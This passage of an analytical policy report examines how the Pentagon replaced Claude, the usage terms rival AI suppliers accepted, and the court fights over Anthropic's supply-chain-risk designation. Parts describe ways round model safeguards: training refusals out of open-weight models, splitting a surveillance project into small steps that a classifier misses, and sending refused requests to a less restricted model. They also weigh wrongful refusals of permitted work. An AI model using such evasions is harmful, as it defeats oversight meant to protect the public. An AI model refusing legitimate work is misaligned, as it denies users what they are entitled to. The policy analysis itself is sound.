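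Her account fits the dates better. If installation had been the main task, the Pentagon could have moved to xAI's model in early March, since xAI already had approval, but it was still testing replacements in June. In October Kahn told the BBC that the late finish showed the Pentagon could not simply plug in and run these systems. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the war and the court cases may also have contributed to the delay, but the long gap between xAI's approval and the end of testing supports her.

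The Pentagon was also using Claude in a fairly simple way. In March, Kahn described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons. A model that ran whole tasks across several military systems would probably take longer to remove, because its replacement would have to get every step right, and a small early difference could spoil the rest of the task. If the Pentagon starts to use models this way, switching could become harder even though its platforms make models easier to install.

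It is hard to tell how much users minded the change. Scientific American cited a Bloomberg report that some defence personnel preferred Claude Gov, and a source told the BBC that staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute. Michael, however, told reporters that people who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. He cited no survey or test. Users may also have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, in which case any upgrade would have seemed an improvement.

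One official told Vincent that tasks taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the government's software, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. The official might therefore have lost almost as much time using Claude on GenAI.mil.

### Why other users left sooner

Suppose employees at a civilian agency use a chat assistant that runs on Claude to draft letters and summarise reports. The assistant is on an unclassified network where the agency has already approved other models. Employees write their own prompts, and no other software depends on the exact form of the answers. An administrator can pick another model, test it on some typical requests and have it running within days. Employees then have to learn what the new model does badly, but they can do so while working.

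Trump's order seems to have assumed something like this, since it told civilian agencies to stop at once. Some private companies moved about as fast. Capital Brief reported that ten defence start-ups were leaving Claude within days of the announcement. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, so a start-up that waited for the courts to rule on this risked losing its main customer.

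The Marine Corps makes a better comparison because it used the same platform, Palantir's Maven, as the commands fighting in Iran. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that Colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. Three days earlier, Stanley had said the Iran operations would need more than a month just to begin the change. The platform cannot explain this difference. The Marines may have built less around Claude, or they may have been willing to use Maven without a language model for a while, since its maps and computer vision do not need one. Smith was also announcing a policy, which is easier than removing software from a system in use.

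After Lin suspended the measures in March, civilian agencies could return to Claude, and many did. By late October about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using it, and weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February, Business Today reported. These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody has verified them independently. On 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement with the GSA that gives agencies a 40% discount and lets them pay for what they use, with no minimum. An agency on those terms could drop Claude again at any time at little cost, so winning these customers has given Anthropic little leverage over them.

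### Who benefits from calling it easy

Sankar gave the most confident account. "It's already been replaced," he said of Claude on 11 October, and he claimed the change had no operational impact. Stan reported that the Pentagon was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who built applications chose among them.

Palantir gains if customers believe this, because the platform becomes the more valuable purchase if any good model will do. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) points out that the company increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which governments use AI. In March, before the replacements were in place, Sankar had sounded less relaxed about losing suppliers. He argued in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026) that it was in the "national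 interest" for AI companies to work with the Pentagon.

His claim could still be true because the Pentagon kept Claude running while it prepared the alternatives. But that would tell us little about how easily one model can replace another, or what would have happened if the Pentagon had lost Claude before the alternatives were ready.

Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and helped end them, so he would look bad if replacing Claude had hurt the military. Even so, some of what he said was against his interest. He called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, and he admitted that a tenth of the work remained after the deadline.

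The people who said Claude was harder to replace are mostly anonymous, and their motives are difficult to judge. Some may have liked Claude or opposed the ban. Reuters and the BBC each spoke to more than one person familiar with the work, which makes it less likely that the accounts were made up. Kahn has no obvious commercial stake, but she was commenting from outside the Pentagon. Anthropic would benefit from evidence that Claude was hard to replace, but it declined to comment to the BBC.

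The dates are better evidence than any of these opinions because they come from officials or from events that the Pentagon did not deny. Stanley's estimate in March, the tests in June and the missed deadline all suggest that replacing Claude took months of work. They don't show that the work was expensive or that the military performed worse.

### Faster approval and the next dispute

The Pentagon has reportedly cut the time for bringing a new supplier onto classified networks from 18 months or more to under three months. The public dates roughly fit the lower figure. Google had a classified agreement by 1 May, and the Pentagon was testing its models by 8 June. OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, and its models reached testing within 101 days. But a model in testing is not yet in everyday use, and each new system may still need its own authority to operate.

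Slow approval was a large part of Anthropic's advantage. In the earlier invented example, the customer gains 20 a month from the model and loses 50 by accepting the limit. Waiting for a substitute would lose the customer 360 over 18 months, or 60 over three months. Accepting the limit is the smaller loss in both cases, so faster approval alone would not quite remove a sole supplier's leverage.

But the Pentagon no longer has a sole supplier. If OpenAI or Google refused a use next year, officials could switch to an already approved model with almost no wait. The developer's leverage would then depend on the quality of its model and on whatever the customer had built around it. The Pentagon has also been through the whole process once. Palantir has presumably rewritten many of Maven's prompts and has tests for comparing models, which should make a second change easier.

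A model with an ability that no rival can match would be an exception. According to Freedom Bunker's account of CNBC's reporting, Michael in May called Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, "a separate national security moment". One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used Mythos models during the dispute. If so, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its analysts' software while some of its staff kept using the Anthropic product that was hardest to replace. Michael's denial on CNBC in November did not rule out continued use of Mythos, because it covered only war activities, supply-chain activities and the things Anthropic refuses to do.

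### What would show that switching costs still matter

Nobody has published the cost of rebuilding Maven's workflows or said who paid. AllMind AI warned investors that Palantir might have to do the work for little or no fee. In that case, the change could have been expensive without giving Anthropic any leverage, because the Pentagon would have paid little or nothing for it. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, so it had a good reason to absorb the cost and keep its customer happy.

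There are no figures on performance before and after the change. Sankar told CBS News that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. He did not say which model the person used. If the job took four hours with Claude and eight with its replacement, planning would take twice as long after the change, but the Pentagon could still truthfully say that AI had made it far faster. A fair test would give both models the same past cases and compare the time taken, the errors, and how often a person had to correct the result.

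Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. If he meant 90% of users or requests, the remaining 10% might have contained the most difficult workflows. A monthly count of requests by model and type of work would show whether that 10% was a few forgotten tools or the core of the targeting system.

The difficulty of replacing a model shows that its developer has leverage only if it changes what a customer agrees to. The Pentagon left Anthropic anyway, so its leaders evidently preferred switching to accepting the two limits, however hard the change was. It would be evidence of leverage if an agency signed a contract with a limit it had first rejected, after its own staff reported how long a replacement would take. So would a waiver that let a command keep using a model whose developer had refused to drop its limits, because the alternatives had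 failed the command's tests.

The missed deadline is a weak sign of this kind. The Pentagon could have switched Claude off at the end of August and accepted the gaps, but it kept using the model for about five more weeks. Anthropic's two limits presumably still applied throughout the seven months, so the Pentagon fought a war under terms it had called unacceptable. But Anthropic got only a delay, and by the end of it the Pentagon had replacements from developers that had accepted terms closer to the Pentagon's.

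## Do suppliers converge on the most permissive terms?

The models that replaced Claude came from companies that had accepted the Pentagon's "lawful use" standard. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* concluded from this that the Pentagon would replace any company that limited military use with one that didn't. The publicly known terms support only part of that claim. Every supplier accepted roughly the same standard, but OpenAI kept more control over its model than Google did, and Nvidia seems to have kept almost none.

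### Seven companies or eight

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection, a start-up. It then added Oracle, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Reports based on the first announcement therefore count seven companies, while the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* now lists eight.

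Neither number is a count of the models the Pentagon could use. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computers that run other companies' models as well as building their own. OpenAI said its entry on the list was the deal it had made in late February, and its models were still not running on classified networks. A Pentagon official said some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts, the Miami Herald's *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* reported.

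### What each supplier accepted

xAI was the first of Anthropic's rivals to agree. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported in February that it had accepted "all lawful use" of its model. The company did not comment, and nobody has reported any exceptions. Senator Warren's office (2026) said in March that it was unclear what xAI had promised about Grok's safeguards, and she asked the Pentagon for a copy of the agreement.

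Google's deal followed in late April. It lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware reported that the contract also has language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If a filter blocked bulk searches of Americans' movements, for example, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen it.

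Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight.

Nvidia gave up more. A person familiar with its agreement told Bloomberg that Nvidia would impose no usage policy or model licence stricter than American law (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Nvidia also agreed to support the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's use must respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under the law, but the agreement apparently sets up no way to monitor this. The agreement covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, not its chips.

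Much less is known about the other suppliers. Microsoft declined to comment, and Amazon mentioned only its long support for the military. Both already worked on classified networks, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsmax, could not establish whether the new agreements changed much for them. The same report describes an unnamed company's agreement that calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. That company may be one whose terms are already partly public, so its agreement may not be another example of a supplier keeping limits.

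OpenAI has published the most, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), but The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the company had released only snippets of the contract.

| Supplier | Use standard | Stated limits | Who interprets them | Technical controls kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Mainly the Pentagon, on Tillipman's reading | Cloud-only; OpenAI runs the safety stack | OpenAI; Tillipman |
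| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without human oversight | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Filters, which Google must help change on request | Washington Examiner; Tom's Hardware |
| xAI (SpaceX) | "All lawful use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Axios |
| Microsoft | "Lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | War Department |
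| Amazon | "Lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | War Department |
| Nvidia | No restriction beyond US law | Respect for civil liberties and constitutional rights under law | Undisclosed; no monitoring reported | None reported | Advisor Perspectives |
| Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | War Department |

Oracle's terms are as unclear as Microsoft's and Amazon's. Accounts of Google's and Nvidia's agreements suggest that the eight companies did not all accept the same usage terms, although The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven had accepted the same ones as OpenAI.

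### How OpenAI's contract treats weapons and surveillance

Under OpenAI's three stated red lines, its models must not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and most of the exceptions refer back to existing law and policy.

For example, the weapons clause forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's Directive 3000.09 may allow a weapon to operate by itself after a person has launched it, so the clause could permit a weapon that Anthropic's ban would have ruled out.

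OpenAI says the agreement refers to these laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording gives a version date only for Directive 3000.09 (January 2023), and that date appears in a sentence about testing, not in the one about human control. The White House told the Pentagon in June to update the directive. If the new version required less human control, the two sides could disagree about which version governed the model, and perhaps only the full contract could settle it.

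The original surveillance clause was also narrow, barring "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this wording would not have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. After widespread criticism, Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences.

The first provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the department's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. That appears to cover Amodei's main example of a dangerous use that the law allows. It goes beyond Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it applies to surveillance of Americans even when it is not mass surveillance.

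Within days of breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted an amendment with wording close to one of the limits it had fought over. A Pentagon official told Axios that the amendment showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Alternatively, the department may have found the limit easier to accept in a form that left it more control.

The new clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which supports that possibility. The phrase could mean only that the law also applies, or it could mean that the ban depends on the law. Tillipman leans towards the second reading. In her account, Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, whereas OpenAI defined its limits by reference to authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

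The word "intentionally" leaves more room for argument. If an analyst asks GPT to combine purchased location records for everyone who attended a protest in Chicago, that is deliberate tracking of Americans, and the clause forbids it. But if the analyst asks who met a suspected foreign agent in Chicago over the past year, the model might trace the movements of 300 Americans, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the agent. The Pentagon could argue that it was intentionally tracking only the agent.

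Tillipman suggests that the contract could define domestic surveillance to include results about Americans that the agency could foresee, or require special handling whenever such results appear. In the Chicago case, the system might then have to hold back the 300 names until a lawyer had reviewed the request.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This assurance could matter more than the wording on surveillance, because those agencies do much of that work. But OpenAI describes the assurance without quoting a clause, and has not explained how it would work on a platform that military commands share with intelligence staff.

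### The cloud and the safety stack

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. Its models run only in cloud data centres, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment, so its models could not power them under this arrangement.

That is a strong safeguard against weapons that must keep working after an enemy jams their communications. It is weaker against a weapon with a reliable connection, because a model in a data centre could in principle choose a target and send the choice to a drone. OpenAI's contract and filters would have to prevent that.

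OpenAI also runs its own safety stack, including classifiers, which are programs that can flag forbidden requests. It says it can update them and check for itself, with help from cleared staff, that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Anthropic had no such control over Claude Gov, so OpenAI had some basis for claiming better enforcement. However, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's contract in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder.

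These controls are less certain to reach every user. If officials use GPT through Palantir's Maven, their requests pass through software that Palantir runs, and OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers receive them in full. A classifier that checks one short question at a time might also miss a surveillance project that an analyst has split into thousands of harmless-looking steps.

The agreement's terms could also conflict if a classifier blocks a lawful request. OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite its right to use the model for all lawful purposes. The White House's June memorandum strengthens the Pentagon's position in such a dispute because it told agencies to prevent companies from being able to disable AI that American forces depend on.

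Tillipman reports that Altman told OpenAI staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Altman hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

If Altman is right, the Pentagon would put up with the filters in OpenAI's safety stack as long as GPT was clearly better than Grok, but would have less reason to once Grok caught up.

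### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published documents suggesting that the Pentagon had wanted OpenAI to change the model as well as the contract. The outlet had obtained more than 400 pages through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one document, an updated OpenAI contract labelled P00003, called for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates".

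Suppose a model refuses 30 out of 1,000 military requests, a refusal rate of 3%. Of these refusals, 29 might be mistakes, such as declining to summarise a manual on storing explosives, and one might be a proper refusal to track Americans. A customer could reasonably want the 29 mistakes fixed, but a target that counts only refusals gives engineers a reason to remove all 30, including the refusal to track Americans.

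OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the version with the phrase was final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate form, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

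The signed form doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase, since several texts could have had the same label. The form may also have concerned other work, because Axios' sources described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal on classified use more than two weeks after it was signed. OpenAI said in its February statement that it was not giving the Pentagon models without safety training. The documents show that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, which nobody involved denies, but they don't show whether OpenAI agreed.

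The request is consistent with what the department had already obtained elsewhere. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems before the dispute. This probably made little difference to the two disputed uses, because people mostly used those systems for office work. On classified networks, the same change could affect surveillance or targeting.

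### Models that nobody can withdraw

Nvidia's agreement could weaken other suppliers' limits more than Google's does, because Nemotron is an open-weight model. The Pentagon can keep a copy of the model's parameters on its own computers, where Nvidia cannot monitor, change or disable it. A licence would normally be the developer's last means of restricting use, but Nvidia reportedly agreed not to use its licence to impose restrictions.

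Refusals trained into an open-weight model are also easier to remove. Engineers can collect requests that the model declines, write the answers they want, and train the model on these examples. TechSpot notes that customers can inspect open models and adapt them to particular defence tasks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that this openness improves safety and security. It lets the government look for hidden flaws, but also lets it make the final decision on what the model will refuse.

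Palantir already offers open models to government customers. NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announced Palantir software for American agencies that uses Nemotron. If GPT refused an official's request on such a platform, the official could send it to Nemotron instead. The platform's limits would then be no stricter than those on the least restricted model that can do the task.

If Nemotron makes too many mistakes on a task, officials may still need GPT or Gemini and have to accept their developers' limits on use. But the two disputed uses may suit open-weight models unusually well. An agency could profile people from purchased records in many small steps, such as matching a phone to an address, and a weaker model might manage most of them. An autonomous weapon may need a model that runs on board without a connection, which OpenAI's cloud-only agreement rules out and an open-weight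 licence allows.

Michael has called open models a priority because he wants an "American alternative" to Chinese ones. Nvidia is one possible source, and Reflection is also developing such models, although it had not released one when it joined the May agreements. Reflection's spokeswoman called its deal a "shared understanding" and a "first step", so the deal may not yet have given the Pentagon any more options.

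### Who took over after earlier refusals

When companies refused this kind of work in the past, other suppliers usually took it. After Google left Project Maven in 2018, Amazon and Microsoft took over its work, and Palantir later became the main integrator. Google had been a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company. ECS Federal held a $142 million drone and satellite surveillance contract within the project, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*. Google's departure left ECS Federal in place, much as replacing Claude left Palantir in place.

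Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025 and accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work in 2026, eight years after leaving Maven. Competition may not have been the only reason, because the company's leaders and the political climate had also changed. But Google seems to have lost the Maven work through its earlier restraint without stopping the programme.

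The second case is facial recognition. In June 2020, during protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three companies restricted the technology within four days of each other. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred American police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

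Three of the best-known technology companies refused at almost the same time to sell facial recognition to police, but specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI already had much of the market, and police forces could still buy from them. Clearview went further than the companies that had withdrawn, because it matched faces against billions of photographs copied from websites.

Amazon extended its restriction, whereas Google eventually dropped its own. One reason for the difference may be that police facial recognition was a tiny part of Amazon's business, so the restriction cost it little. The three companies' decisions also drew attention to the issue while cities such as Boston and Portland, Oregon, were passing their own bans, which applied to an agency whichever supplier it used.

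Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's military work but later refused to sell facial recognition to police. A company's willingness to refuse seems to depend on the particular use, the cost and the public mood, so it would be a mistake to sort suppliers permanently into strict and permissive ones.

### Why some limits survived

The clearest evidence for convergence is that all eight companies in the May announcement accepted some version of the lawful use standard, which Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. Officials also told Bloomberg that they wanted to avoid depending on any one company "or set of limitations". They were adding suppliers partly so that no supplier's limits would matter much.

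But the contracts differ in other respects. Michael told CNBC on the day of the announcement that guardrails were "negotiable" and that companies had "different views" on them, although he had earlier wanted the same terms for every company. OpenAI kept its safety stack, and Google apparently obtained at least some wording on weapons and surveillance. If competition had already pushed every supplier to the most permissive terms, OpenAI would presumably have had to give up as much as Nvidia did.

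OpenAI's amendment is the best evidence that public objections can strengthen a limit. The employees' open letter added to the pressure on the company, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store, as Tillipman recounts. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI had a large consumer business, so losing ordinary users could hurt it more than annoying the Pentagon.

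Timing also helped OpenAI. In early March the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic and had approved only xAI as an alternative, so it had good reason to keep OpenAI willing. By late April it had more choices, and Google accepted looser control over its filters. This fits the idea that a supplier's leverage falls as rivals sign, but the comparison covers only two companies, which may also have wanted different things. xAI accepted broad terms before either of them, even though the Pentagon had fewer choices then.

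Staff objections did not always work. Google signed even though hundreds of its employees had urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that week to reject classified AI work. They argued that because the work was secret, harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones in February, after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI limited its part to translating spoken commands into digital instructions, and kept out of drone control and target selection. xAI was the only leading developer to bid for the contest's autonomous drone software, according to Axios. Google and OpenAI could both hold back from the most controversial work, but the Pentagon still had a bidder.

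These examples suggest that competition has made lawful use the normal starting point, though some differences between suppliers remain. Those differences protect the public only when the Pentagon needs a stricter supplier's model for the disputed task. As the earlier probability example showed, the Pentagon can avoid a limit if just one capable supplier doesn't impose it, and it may have at least two such suppliers in xAI and Nvidia.

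### The documents that would settle it

The Intercept's records come mostly from the prototype deals of July 2025 and their later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. They include one contract that reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the outlet was still waiting in September for the equivalent Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts.

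The Pentagon could end the argument over "minimal refusal rates" by releasing OpenAI's final contract with every amendment and its date. It could do so without revealing any operation, since OpenAI has already published some of the clauses. The full text would also show whether the surveillance ban depends on the Pentagon's reading of the law.

The other suppliers' clauses on permitted use and control of filters would be the most useful evidence. If Microsoft's or Amazon's contract contained OpenAI's wording on purchased data, the amendment would have begun to spread. If later changes to OpenAI's contract had removed that wording, or given the Pentagon control of the safety stack, the case for convergence on the most permissive terms would be much stronger. A single set of contracts from May could not show convergence, because it happens over time.

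Palantir's agreements with developers also matter, since they may set different terms for the same model when officials use it through Maven. Records of how each model behaves in practice matter too. The Pentagon could publish how many requests each model refused, the broad reasons, and how often officials then gave the same task to another model. If officials regularly moved refused surveillance tasks from GPT to Grok or Nemotron, OpenAI's limits would have little effect, however strict its contract.

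## Can one developer hold its limits alone?

By autumn 2026 the Pentagon had several other models to choose from, so Anthropic's refusal no longer limited it much. The refusal was still costing Anthropic more than its own Pentagon contract, because a supply-chain-risk designation also stops other companies from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results within a month.

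### Two statutes and two verbs

Each statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk and defines that risk with a list of verbs. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data from it, "or otherwise manipulate" it.

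Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case under Section 3252, the older law, on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law's history supported her reading. A Senate committee had worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code, and the Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

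On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, Anthropic had manipulated the product's design and operation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which need not imply bad intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions".

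The difference in the two laws' wording allows both results. Anthropic's good faith was close to a complete defence under the older law but irrelevant under the newer one. According to the National Law Review, the majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, and said that the older law's terms "adversary" and "subvert" more clearly suggest hostile intent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the last verb in a list takes its meaning from the others. If a city forbids people to "smash, deface or otherwise alter" a statue, most readers would take "alter" to mean damage, though the word alone would also cover a restorer's cleaning. Henderson would likewise limit "otherwise manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts. She thought the majority's reading would leave the law's references to hostile conduct with almost no effect. The government could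 then designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful restrictions applied in good faith.

The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and honest companies extract data every day. But the National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a nonpaying customer could "deny" the government access, and one that sends routine updates could "manipulate" its product. It is hard to believe that Congress meant a law about sabotage to cover nearly every software supplier, so Henderson's reading seems better.

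### What the ruling means for trained-in limits

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer can still legally train limits into a model, such as refusing to help surveil Americans, but the Pentagon may treat that training as a reason to exclude the model. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could apply to all of them, and the Pentagon can choose which ones to exclude.

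Being open about its limits gives a developer little protection under this ruling. Lin considered it important that Anthropic had announced its limits, because publishing a product's terms is not a way to sabotage it. But the majority read Section 4713 to mean that a restriction can count as manipulation whether it is announced or hidden.

The two courts also emphasised different facts about the product. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges may have been counting the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version of Claude. Lin discussed those refusals and found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

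She relied more on evidence about how Anthropic delivers models to the military. A delivered model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The majority was more concerned with future versions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised.

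Testing would not remove that fear entirely. Suppose a new model wrongly refuses one request in 50,000, and testers try 10,000. There is about an 82% chance that they will see no wrongful refusals, yet a system that handles 50,000 requests a day would average one a day. A commander has reason to worry about this, but the worry applies to any developer's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

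The ruling gives developers a reason to keep limits out of training and put them only in contracts, where a customer can most easily break them unnoticed. Even that might not be safe, because a developer that insists on a contract term shows the Pentagon which tasks it might later train its model to refuse.

### Alternatives, urgency and speech

Differences in the statutes' wording explain only some of the courts' disagreement. Both laws, for example, required the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found only boilerplate. Hegseth had sent six identical notices to congressional committees without the required discussion of alternatives. He could have ended the contracts in the ordinary way, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition.

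The appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude system by system. Anthropic objected that the designation branded it a threat to the country. The judges replied that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging. That seems doubtful, because ending Anthropic's own contracts would not have stopped other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

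The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. Lin said the Constitution required it except in an emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit judges who heard Anthropic's case held that a chance to contest the designation afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

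According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. A gradual withdrawal can make sense even for a dangerous product, if removing it suddenly would be worse. But a department that can take six months to remove a product probably also has time to wait a week for its supplier's answer.

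On free speech, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her evidence included a memo of 2 March in which Michael blamed the increased risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Amodei had argued for AI regulation for years, and the Pentagon had kept doing business with his company. A dispute over contract terms fits Michael's email better than a fear of sabotage does, because a new contract could have settled such a dispute. In California, however, the government argued that the risk of sabotage existed whatever the contract said.

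Part of the difference may come from what each court was reviewing. Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and a ban Hegseth had announced on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Both measures went so far beyond military systems that punishment was the most likely explanation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, and the Pentagon could more easily give a reason for it other than punishment.

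Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, thought Lin had overlooked the military's difficulty. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that operational uncertainty arises when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. That is close to what Lin decided, and it would better justify changing suppliers than banning Anthropic from other companies' work.

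### What Anthropic could still win

In its October petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. The two sides had still not settled the case.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling too. The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

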